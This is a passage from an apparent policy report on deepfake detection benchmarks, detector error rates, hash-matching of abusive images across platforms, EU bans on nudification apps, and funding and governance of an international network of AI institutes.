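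Detectors can also be trained without fakes. A team that included Germany's Max Planck Institute for Informatics used more than 450 hours of real video to teach a system how faces move in speech, so that it could flag videos in which the movements look wrong. 刘 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%*, that the system caught nearly 95 per cent of fakes made with OpenAI's Sora 2, on which earlier detectors did little better than chance. It isn't yet suitable for real-time use. The result suggests that detectors need not fail on new generators, but partners should run the system on DF26 and count the genuine videos it flags before they rely on it.

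### Shared tests since 2020

For the Deepfake Detection Challenge, Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who agreed to let software alter their faces, and used 960 of them in the dataset. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that 2,114 teams took part. The organisers tested the entries on 10,000 clips that no team had seen, half of them from the internet. The best AUROC on the internet videos was 73.4. Entries were also measured by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most. The winning entry's log loss was 0.20 on clips made like the training data and 0.66 on internet videos, close to the 0.69 it would have got by answering "50 per cent" every time.

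*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on files that journalists and social media users had reported as suspicious in 2024. GenConViT, an open-source video detector, scored 96 on older tests and 63 on these files. The scores of three audio detectors fell from almost 100 to between 43 and 58. The paper reports average falls of 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, although the video scores it lists give an average fall of about 41 per cent.

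Commercial detectors did better, but none reached the 90 per cent accuracy that Chandra and colleagues consider a low estimate for trained analysts. The best audio result is probably too high, because when analysts couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

The ASVspoof challenges test detectors of faked speech. In the 2021 round, which had 54 teams, detectors coped fairly well with compression but did not generalise across recordings from different datasets, according to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022). For the 2024 round, volunteers built attacks and tested them on stand-in detectors. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) found in *ASVspoof 5* that the attacks seriously weakened the organisers' own detectors, but that the entrants' systems did much better. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof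 5 Challenge* (2024) notes that the speech is all English. For faked environmental sounds, the subject of the challenge described in *ESDD 2026* (2025), the error rate was notably higher when the generation method was absent from the detectors' training data.

| Test | Size | Languages | Source of the fakes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2020 | 128,154 clips, plus internet videos in the final test | Speech not scored | Altered videos of paid actors; the internet | AUROC 73.4 on internet videos |
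| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio, 1,975 images | 52 | 88 websites | Accuracy 78% (video), 89% (audio), 82% (images) |
| ASVspoof 5, 2024 | 400 speakers for training, 785 for development | English | Volunteers; 16 kinds of attack in the final test | Entrants well ahead of the organisers' detectors |
| DF26, 2026 | 271 real and 2,420 fake clips | None (silent) | Seven video models from 2025 and 2026 | AUROC 69.7 |

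Governments are now building their own tests. In NIST's GenAI programme, some teams generate content and others try to detect it. The pilot results in Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, cover only text, and in October 2026 NIST still listed the image and audio rounds as upcoming. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a separate programme for forensic laboratories. This programme trains detectors on older fakes and tests them on both older and newer ones, so the gap between the two scores shows how quickly a tool goes out of date.

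Britain held its first Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2024, using about two million real and synthetic files and receiving 17 submissions. The UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* says that data closer to real casework would have helped. A second event in January 2026 drew more than 350 people, including staff from INTERPOL and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, according to the government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. Biometric Update reports that 16 teams worked through five live scenarios, each with its own data. The government is also testing detectors against fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse, and its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* says the results will set standards for industry once the work is complete.

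Buyers need to know which product got which result. Chandra and colleagues' contracts required them to keep the commercial detectors anonymous, so a newsroom can't use their results to choose one. Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that the US Department of Homeland Security plans to publish named results in the next round of its identity-check tests, which include deepfake detection. Countries that share a test should require every company that enters to let its results be published by name.

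### What 95 per cent accuracy means in practice

Even a very good detector can be wrong about most of the files it flags if fakes are rare. If 1 per cent of a million uploads are fake, there are 10,000 fakes and 990,000 genuine files. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds flags 9,500 of the fakes and 49,500 of the genuine files, so only about 16 per cent of the 59,000 flagged files are fake. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of fakes among uploads.

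| Share of uploads that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

Estimates of the true share differ enormously. Dolhansky and colleagues thought in 2020 that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, now estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Most test sets contain roughly as many fakes as genuine files or more, so their accuracy figures can mislead a platform where fakes are rarer. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest correcting for this with a weighted precision:

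correct flags ÷ (correct flags + α × false flags),

where α is the number of genuine files per fake in real traffic divided by the same ratio in the test. If the test is half fake and real traffic is 1 per cent fake, α is 99. A detector with 95 correct flags and 5 false ones in the test then has a weighted precision of 95 ÷ (95 + 495), or 16 per cent again.

As with watermarks, a stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more fakes. The best commercial image detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* caught 71 per cent of the fakes, and its published scores imply that it flagged roughly 1 per cent of genuine images. Among the same million uploads, it would miss 2,900 fakes and flag about 17,000 files, of which about 40 per cent would be fake.

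Platforms shouldn't delete files solely because a detector flags them, since most of the people affected would have posted something genuine. They can send flagged files to human reviewers, but reviewing 59,000 files at 30 seconds each takes about 490 hours. A second detector would reduce the number to 11,500 files, 78 per cent of them fake, if it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. Two detectors trained on the same data will probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

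For police, the danger is overlooking real victims. UK officers can find up to a million child abuse images on one seized phone. If 1 per cent of those images were AI-generated and officers set aside everything the detector flagged, they would overlook 49,500 images of real children. Officers can use the detector's scores to decide which images to examine first, but not to rule out a real victim.

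Newsrooms check fewer files, and most of those already look suspicious, which makes a flag more reliable and a clean result less so. Suppose half of 100 doubtful clips are fake, and a detector catches 60 per cent of the fakes and clears 95 per cent of the genuine clips. About 30 per cent of the clips it clears will be fake, so reporters still have to find the original recording or someone who was there.

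Detectors are more useful on a narrower set of videos. The UK Electoral Commission is developing a system to warn candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). The commission's chief executive cited a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, appeared to withdraw. If a system checks only widely shared videos of named candidates, rather than every upload, a higher share of the videos it checks will probably be fake, and staff will have fewer false alarms to clear in those three hours.

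### Evidence from outside North America and Europe

There is little evidence on how well detectors work in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The closest figure comes from Chandra and colleagues, who retrained audio detectors on part of their data and found that accuracy was still 7.21 per cent lower on average for speech in languages other than English. The figure groups German with Hindi, so it doesn't show how well a detector would work in any particular region.

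The data are too sparse for a more detailed answer. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is 78.7 per cent English. If that share holds for its audio, about 12 hours are left for 41 other languages, or some 18 minutes each on average. Chandra and colleagues found no significant effect of skin colour on the performance of image detectors, but they note that the detectors did so badly overall that a difference might not have shown. A ministry in Nairobi that buys a detector based on these tests is therefore guessing how it will handle Swahili phone calls. Local recordings would reduce that uncertainty, but outside teams can't easily collect them without local help, so joint work on detectors would add the most by gathering these recordings.

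### How to build a test set that countries can share

**Partners should get people's consent to alter their footage as well as to film them.** The Deepfake Detection Challenge used paid actors who had agreed to both. For sexual deepfakes, partners could follow NIST's *GenAI*, which builds its fakes from AI-generated faces that belong to no real person. They would still need genuine recordings of consenting people in ordinary settings to measure how often detectors mistake real recordings for fakes.

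**A test set needs enough people in every group.** Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 genuine recordings. Doing this for each of ten languages therefore takes about 4,600, and reporting results by skin tone within each language takes several times more. DF26 is too small because it has only 271 real clips. Each country could hire its own speakers and use the same filming instructions.

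Shared datasets should include damaged copies, because real evidence has often been sent through a messaging app or filmed from another screen. Background music cut the accuracy of the audio detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 by 17.94 per cent and made them miss many more fakes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors. Partners should damage genuine files in the same ways as fakes, or a detector could score well by flagging anything blurry. They should also keep all copies of one recording, and all recordings of one person, in the same part of the dataset.

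Partners should keep one part of the shared data secret. Developers can submit their detectors for the organisers to run, as they did in 2020. Partners should test the detectors as users will receive them, without retraining. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) tested 23 versions of image detectors this way, using 2.6 million images from 291 generators.

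**The shared test should add new generators on a fixed schedule.** *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection* (2021) describes a plan for a hidden test set that would grow harder as forgery improved. Computing is relatively cheap. Shykula and colleagues needed about 440 hours on graphics processors to make 1,626 videos with open models, which would cost about $1,300 at $3 an hour. Commercial generators come with fees and legal limits. The platform they used forbids training on its output, and they left out official statements because they feared breaking its terms. Governments could ask the companies to exempt the shared test from such terms.

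### Whether to publish data and detectors

Open data and detectors help most where money is short. Commercial detectors charge for each file, and even Chandra and colleagues could not afford to run all 22 on the full dataset. After retraining, the best free detectors reached 75 per cent accuracy on video and 86 per cent on audio, compared with 78 and 89 per cent for the best commercial ones. Chandra and colleagues infer that the companies' advantage may come mainly from their training data. If so, countries could give small newsrooms most of the benefit of a commercial detector by sharing good data.

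Forgers can also practise on published data and detectors, and they may not need many attempts. If a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and each version of a fake has an independent chance of passing, a forger who makes 20 versions has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Both Deepfake-Eval-2024 and DF26 therefore require people to apply for access.

Secrecy gives limited protection, though. The attackers in ASVspoof 5 practised on substitute detectors, and a forger can do the same with any free detector that resembles the secret one. The entrants' much better results also suggest that defenders gain from seeing such attacks. A secret detector is also hard to challenge, because a defendant whose alibi video it has flagged needs an independent expert who can examine the tool and its error rates.

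Partners have more reason to share data openly than finished detectors. A forger who downloads old fakes learns little that the generator itself wouldn't reveal, but one who has a detector can immediately check every new fake against it. Partners could publish the training data, the scoring code and a basic detector, and offer newsrooms the best detector as an online service with a daily limit. Access rules need care. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is open to research institutions and people who can show that they work on detection, which may be hard for a three-person fact-checking site in Dakar to prove. A regional press association could vouch for such a site. When a new secret test set replaces the old one, partners could publish the old one as training data wherever consent and licences allow.

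## Blocking known abusive images across platforms and borders

Software can recognise a file that someone has already identified as abusive much more easily than a detector can classify a new one. Hash matching does this by comparing short fingerprints of files, so platforms can block copies without sending each other the picture. It works whether a camera or an AI model made the original.

### From one image to a shared list

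Suppose a man posts a sexual deepfake of his former partner on one website and threatens to post it on others.

1. She selects the picture on a reporting service's website, and software on her phone calculates its fingerprint, or hash.
2. The phone sends the hash to the service. The picture stays on the phone.
3. The service adds the hash to a list and sends the list to participating platforms.
4. Each platform calculates the hash of every new upload in the same way and compares it with the list.
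5. If two hashes match, the platform blocks the upload or asks a moderator to look at it.

A hotline or a platform can also start the process when its staff find an illegal image.

The type of hash determines which copies the platforms catch. An exact hash such as SHA-256 stops matching if the file changes at all, so resizing the picture is enough to evade it. A perceptual hash is based on roughly what the picture looks like, so a resized copy gets almost the same hash. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* lists Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ as examples of perceptual hashing.

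PDQ shrinks the picture, turns it grey and blurs it to a grid of 64 by 64 points. It then uses a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. PDQ keeps 256 of the coarse patterns and writes a 1 for each that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. Compression mostly alters fine detail, which PDQ has already discarded.

To compare two hashes, software counts the bits that differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one bit. Under PDQ's instructions, as quoted on the programming documentation site pkg.go.dev, two hashes match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. Other published guidance sets the limit at 30 bits. As with watermarks, partners need to agree on one value.

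If an edit has a 10 per cent chance of flipping each bit, independently of the others, a threshold of 31 catches about 89 per cent of the copies. If the chance is 15 per cent, it catches only about 11 per cent. Raising the threshold to 45 would bring that back up to 89 per cent, but it would also match more innocent pictures.

Those false matches would rarely come from chance alone. Two random hashes differ in about 128 bits, and fewer than one random pair in 10³⁶ would come within 31. Real photographs are less random. Two portraits against a white wall, for example, have similar patterns of light and dark. Suppose one innocent upload in a million differs from a listed hash by 32 to 45 bits. A platform with 100 million uploads a day would then get 100 extra false matches daily if it raised its matching threshold from 31 bits to 45. PDQ gives each picture a quality score, which platforms can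 use to skip pictures too plain to match reliably.

### Who runs the lists

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, is for adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share. By November 2025 it had handled more than 785,000 cases, according to UK SIC's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Bluesky was among the newest platforms to join. O'Brien reports in *Google will use hashes to find and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery* that Google also agreed to use StopNCII's hashes in its search engine, later than much of the industry.

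Two organisations keep the main lists of child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline whose staff look at every image before adding its hash, as IWF's *All-time hash data* explains. Analysts at its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), review each file at least three times, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC also runs Take It Down, which works like StopNCII for pictures of people under 18.

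| List | Size | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | 2 million images (November 2025) | Participating platforms |
| IWF | 3.2 million images and videos (end of 2025) | 54 members |
| NCMEC | 12.1 million hashes (end of 2025) | 78 companies |
| Take It Down | 273,000 images and videos submitted in 2025 | Participating platforms |

The same picture can be on several lists, so adding up the sizes would overstate the total.

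Much of the material in circulation is old. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, and only 48 per cent were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in its reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Matching known pictures spares analysts from viewing them again and leaves more time for new ones, which may show a child still in danger.

Companies also use Lantern, a programme of the Tech Coalition, to share signals about suspicious activity, such as an account or web address linked to abuse. The Tech Coalition is an alliance of 60 technology companies. Its *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) reports more than 350,000 actions against accounts, web addresses and content through Lantern. A signal can lead a platform to an abuser whose pictures are not on any list, but it reveals more about a person than an image hash does, so access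 to it needs stricter rules.

### New images that no list contains

A hash list catches only copies of images already on it, but a generator can produce a new picture every few seconds. If the man in the example makes 50 more deepfakes of his former partner, the hash she first submitted will probably match none of them, and she would have to find and submit each one. A detector for unknown fakes might catch some, but such detectors make errors.

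The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That was 40 per cent more than in all of 2025, for which Pandey (2026) gives a total of 4,512 in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a 2025 total of 4,586, which would make the increase 38 per cent.

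AI-generated videos have increased faster. The IWF found 3,443 in 2025, more than 260 times as many as in 2024. It put 65 per cent of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of videos of real children. But the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) notes that these figures come partly from the organisation's own searches and do not measure how common the material is worldwide.

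American figures are even easier to misread. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in AI training data. Those reports contained nothing that could help identify an offender or victim. Of the rest, more than 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

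Children are also reporting fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, passes their pictures to the IWF. By the end of June 2026 the IWF had confirmed 268 reports of illegal images that appeared to be faked, compared with 221 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

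Hash lists still help block copies of an AI-generated image after someone finds the first one. British law treats a realistic AI-generated abuse image like a photograph, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) adds hashes of both to the same list.

### Banning the tools

Governments can also act against the software that makes the images. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists three forbidden acts:

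- selling a system in order to create such material
- selling one without reasonable safety measures against it
- using a system to create it

The second is the broadest, because it applies to general image generators as well as specialised apps. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards providers need. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The law leaves room for argument about what is reasonable, and the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

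Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the first day of its ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which came under Estonian law, appeared to be down. One day is too short to judge a ban, but other countries matter because most visits to these sites come from outside the EU. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, just over six million of them from the EU. If all ten blocked EU visitors and changed nothing else, about five-sixths of the visits would continue.

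The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. App stores and search engines may be easier to reach than an anonymous site owner abroad. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend extending duties to payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online, and 22 members were named on pages that sent visitors to a nudification tool.

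Other countries' laws only partly overlap with the EU's. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse material, a ban that can prevent such images from being made. The United States and Britain require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. By November 2025, 72 countries had signed a UN cybercrime treaty that would require them to criminalise the unauthorised sharing of an adult's intimate images.

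Some digital rights groups object to how the EU wrote its ban. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) accepts that the law is meant to address real harms but argues that legislators rushed it through the wrong procedure. Before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that open-source developers could become liable for other people's misuse even if they had taken proper precautions. The "reasonable safety measures" test answers part of this concern. But the IWF reports that abusers quickly adopted open-source video models released in 2025, and fining an app will not stop someone who already has such a model on a home computer.

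### Letting testers check for illegal images

A regulator can't easily tell whether a developer's safeguards work, because in many countries a tester who gets a model to produce an abuse image commits a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal exception that would let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce these images.

Without such permission, testers can check training data against the hash lists and see whether a model refuses clearly worded requests, but neither check shows what a determined user could get the model to produce. With permission, a small team could try known ways around the safeguards on an isolated computer, record how many attempts succeed, and delete the images under agreed rules.

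Testers can miss a model's ability to produce illegal images if they make too few attempts. A model that produces one in every 100 attempts on average has only about a 5 per cent chance of producing none in 300 attempts. If the rate is one in 500, that chance rises to more than half, and an abuser can easily make 500 attempts. Reports should therefore state how many attempts the testers made and what methods they used, instead of calling a model safe.

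Countries could share these results without sharing any images or working prompts. An authorised team in Britain could tell Kenya's institute that a model failed 12 of 1,000 attempts, and Kenya could act on that result without changing its own criminal law or exposing its staff to the material. The developer would get the details it needs to repair the model.

### Secret lists, political speech and private messages

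Outsiders can't easily audit a list of child abuse images, because they can't lawfully view the images and can't tell from the hashes what the images show. A wrong entry could cause an innocent person to lose an account. Staff at the IWF and NCMEC check their own entries repeatedly, but a judge or a hotline in another country could also examine a random sample. If the reviewer found no mistakes in 1,000 images, the error rate would probably be below 0.3 per cent. That could still mean more than 9,000 wrong entries on the IWF's list, so people also need a way to appeal.

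Lists that victims submit have a different weakness. The service never sees the pictures, so a politician could submit the hash of an embarrassing but lawful photograph. Platforms can prevent this misuse by having a moderator look at the first match for each submitted hash before they block further copies.

Critics also fear that governments will extend the lists to political speech. This would be technically easy, because software matches a protest photograph in the same way as an abuse image. The best protection is a narrow legal definition and a separate list for each kind of harm. Platforms should be able to stop using a list if its owner breaks the rules. It also helps if the owner is independent of government. The IWF, for example, is a charity, though the Home Office has funded its team of image assessors.

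Known images are harder to block in private messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the matching software would have to run on one of their phones. The software could produce false matches, and a government could later demand a longer list, even if the software reported only matches, as supporters say it would. The IWF is campaigning for the EU's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, and negotiators have resumed talks on it. Partners don't need to wait for the outcome, because countries that disagree about private messages can still use the same list for public posts.

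### A strong case for cooperation

Few shared resources have legal support as broad as lists of known abusive images. All 196 Interpol member countries outlaw material that meets Interpol's baseline definition. The IWF labels each hash with details of what the image shows, so its list also fits the laws of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The hotlines that find the images already work together, and INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026) reports data from 57 hotlines in 52 countries.

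Sharing a hash also reveals little. A PDQ hash has 256 bits, far too few to rebuild a photograph, and contains nothing about a company's models or a government's secrets. The main danger is that an abuser who obtained the list of hashes could edit a picture until it no longer matched. Partners should therefore give the list only to platforms they have vetted, and let smaller sites send hashes to a service that checks for matches.

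Low adoption is the weak point. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but only 78, about 4 per cent, use its hash list. Those 78 may handle a much larger share of the world's pictures, since five companies sent more than 75 per cent of the industry's reports. But Shultz and colleagues find that most deepfake pornography is on small sites, often offshore. NCMEC's list is voluntary, while Britain's online safety codes require services to use hash matching against child abuse material. Other governments could copy that requirement and let companies meet it with any recognised list.

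### Less harm or only more removals

Most published figures count activity. UK SIC reports how many images StopNCII protects, but not how many uploads platforms have blocked. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the images came down after an average of 2.6 days. These figures show that the notices worked, but not how many people saw the images before removal or whether the images reappeared.

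Changes in the number of reports are hard to interpret. The Star's *Websites selling child sex abuse doubled in 2025, watchdog says* (2026) notes that better detection by companies may explain part of the increase. RTÉ reports that abuse material traced to the Netherlands fell from 11,779 instances in 2024 to 1,289 in 2025 after enforcement there, but some of it may have moved to servers in other countries.

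Hash matching very probably reduces how often people see known images, because a blocked upload has no viewers on that platform. This helps the woman in the example even if her former partner keeps the file. There is no comparable evidence that matching reduces the number of people who make or look for such images. Shultz and colleagues want governments to measure success by prevention rather than takedowns, which would require different data.

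As they bring in small sites, partners could collect some evidence on whether matching works. If 40 sites want to join and staff can connect only 20 in the first six months, they could choose those 20 at random. A hotline would then count how often known images appeared on the public pages of both groups, and on a few sites that had refused to join. Fewer images on the connected sites than on those still waiting would show that matching works there. A rise on the sites that refused would suggest that some of the material had moved there.

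## Paying for shared work, keeping it current and deciding who takes part

A hash list is useful only while someone adds new images, connects new sites and corrects wrong entries. Other shared items also get worse without upkeep, as test questions leak, generators change and scammers adopt new stories. The grant often ends once the item is built, and each user then has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay for upkeep.

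Partners should agree who will pay to renew a benchmark before they pay anyone to build it. Suppose renewal costs $50,000 a year and is worth $20,000 a year to each of ten institutes. None of them would pay the whole bill alone, even though renewal is worth $200,000 to the group and an equal share is only $5,000. Renewal can also be cheaper than starting again. A benchmark that costs $300,000 to build and lasts two years costs $150,000 per year of use. If five annual renewals keep it useful for six years, the total is $550,000, or about $92,000 a year.

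### Five jobs and three possible homes

Every shared item needs an owner for five jobs. Hosting means keeping the files and software available and answering users' questions. Renewal means adding new questions, languages or generators. Security covers who gets access and what happens after a leak. Handling appeals means hearing, for example, from a developer who thinks a grader misread its model's answers. Retirement means telling users to stop relying on the item and keeping an archive so that old results still make sense. Partners easily forget appeals and retirement because neither seems urgent when an item is new.

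*Safer together* (2024), an article by The Future Society, compares possible homes for the Network's secretariat. The table applies the article's reasoning to shared items and adds industry consortia as another option.

| Home | Advantages | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead institute | Steady planning; existing staff and computers | Other countries may see it as biased; one government can change its priorities |
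| Industry consortium | Money, engineers and access to models | Companies may shape tests of their own products; members can leave |
| International body, such as the UN or OECD | Reaches countries without institutes; can share costs in proportion to national income | Slow decisions; less attention to the most advanced AI; companies may hesitate to give access |

Countries can also take turns leading, as G7 members do. This spreads influence, but each handover can change the agenda and lose knowledge.

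Different kinds of shared work suit different organisations. A secret test that needs new questions every few months suits a lead institute, which can act without waiting for a vote. A media-marking standard suits a consortium, because the companies that write it also have to build it into their products. Incident definitions change slowly and need many countries' agreement, so an international body is a reasonable choice to maintain them. In each case, a second organisation should hold a full copy and agree in advance to take over if the first one stops.

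The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations set up in 2023, shows why it matters that someone can replace a fund's manager. The Meridian Institute, which managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and in December 2025 announced 11 new grants worth more than $5 million.

### What became of the $11 million

In November 2024, governments and foundations pledged money for synthetic-content research but did not pool it in one fund. The pledges NIST lists total $11.27 million, counting each yearly pledge once.

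| Funder | Pledge | One-year amount |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the American foreign aid agency | One fiscal year | $3.80 million |
| Knight Foundation | Single sum | $3.00 million |
| South Korea | Yearly for four years | $1.80 million |
| Australia | Yearly | $1.42 million |
| AI Safety Fund | Single sum | $1.00 million |
| Omidyar Network | Single sum | $0.25 million |

USAID meant its share, about a third of the total, for safe and responsible AI in its partner countries, including research on synthetic content. NIST did not say how much would go to that research.

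The Trump administration began dismantling USAID two months later. It suspended all foreign aid programmes in January 2025, and by late February it had ended 5,800 USAID awards, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) reports that the losses included AI projects, among them a programme with Mozilla to promote responsible computing in countries such as Kenya, a member of the Network. Neither account mentions the $3.8 million. USAID may have spent some of it before January, but it seems unlikely that much reached researchers studying synthetic media.

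The AI Safety Fund invited proposals on synthetic content, but the 11 project titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents, and none mentions synthetic content. The fund may have supported such work less visibly, but there is no sign in that round of grants that the $1 million paid for what the pledge described.

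South Korea's record looks better. In October 2025, deepfake detection was among the key projects of its safety institute, which was to channel the pledged money, according to Asia Business Daily. DigitalToday reports that the science ministry is also starting a research programme on deepfake crime, with 30 billion won (about $20 million) to spend by 2030. DigitalToday doesn't link this programme to the pledge, so it's unclear whether the two sums overlap.

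NIST's fact sheet named nobody to track the payments, so all of these pledges are hard to monitor. A pooled fund with one manager is easier to check. In July 2025, Britain's institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million to fund research on making AI follow human intentions. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund has since grown to £27 million and that the Canadian and Australian institutes have joined. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and published the names of the 60 winners.

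OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the pooled fund's £27 million, about a fifth, so the manager needs rules that keep donors from influencing which projects win. A smaller arrangement may suit a single shared tool. AI Singapore's *AI for Deepfake Detection*, for example, describes a joint call that South Korea and Singapore launched for research on detectors that work across languages and cultures. Whatever form partners choose, they should publish a yearly table of what each funder promised, what it paid and what the money produced.

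### A new name and a new coordinator

The Network's leadership has changed as well as its funding. It began with the United States as chair and a mission statement about international cooperation on AI safety. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported for MLex that a draft document called this a "re-focus" of its priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new purpose is to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do, and presents public trust as a way to get more people to use AI.

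According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for American interests. Every member presumably has national interests in mind, but the aim of countering authoritarian influence will make it harder to bring in China.

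One reading is that the change weakened safety work. It followed similar moves in Washington, where the US AI Safety Institute lost "safety" from its name in June 2025 and NIST's AI Safety Consortium did too a year later. The National (2026) reports that the consortium's expanded goals include AI innovation and adoption. The Network's output has also narrowed. Since the change, it has published advice on how to run evaluations but no new joint test. UK AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting doesn't mention synthetic content, one of the three topics at the launch.

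The less political name may instead have kept the members together. Haven (2024) described doubts about the Network's future at its first meeting, two weeks after Donald Trump's election. Two years later it still had all ten members, and the American centre had hosted the San Diego meeting where members confirmed the new name. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued membership among several safety measures that the Trump administration has kept. It advises Europeans to present joint work to Washington as protection against catastrophic risk, cyberattacks or harm to children, and to avoid the label "AI safety".

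Each reading fits part of the evidence. The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay, and the work did become narrower. But the name may not have caused the narrowing, because the last published joint test was in July 2025, five months before the name changed. The planned guidance on AI agents will be a better indication of whether the Network still does safety work. If it covers how to test whether agents cause harm, that work will be continuing under another name. If it covers only how well agents complete tasks, members that want joint safety tests will need to organise them in smaller groups.

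### Countries and bodies outside the Network

Countries outside the Network have few formal ways to influence its tests. Some are building their own institutes, and All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* includes India, Brazil and Israel in this second wave. Others may never have the staff for one. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) argues that it could be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to join, and suggests regional institutes instead. The European Union already has a seat as a regional body, and the African Union or ASEAN could do something similar.

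Adan and colleagues also propose three levels of membership. Core members would have established institutes, voting rights and access to everything the Network shares. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is newer, could join working groups and use some of the shared resources but not vote. Observers, including companies and universities, would contribute to particular projects. Chinese researchers or university centres could take part as associates or observers even if the Network did not admit their government.

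This would let more countries help without giving all of them sensitive tests. But it would create a visible ranking, and a government might stay away rather than accept a lower rank. Partners can avoid some of this by setting access separately for each item. For instance, anyone could use and improve a public set of Swahili prompts, while only vetted people could see a test on pathogens. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence took part in Singapore's red-teaming challenge without any decision about Chinese membership of the Network.

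China also has its own forums, including its safety association, the World Internet Conference, and an AI development and cooperation centre with the BRICS group of emerging economies. *Safer together* recommends that the Network engage with that centre. The UN offers the widest membership, and in 2024 it was planning an international scientific panel on AI and a global policy dialogue. Adan and colleagues see a fair exchange in which the Network supplies technical knowledge and speed, and the UN supplies legitimacy. *Safer together* is more cautious and advises the Network to be selective about UN projects so that it keeps its independence and technical focus.

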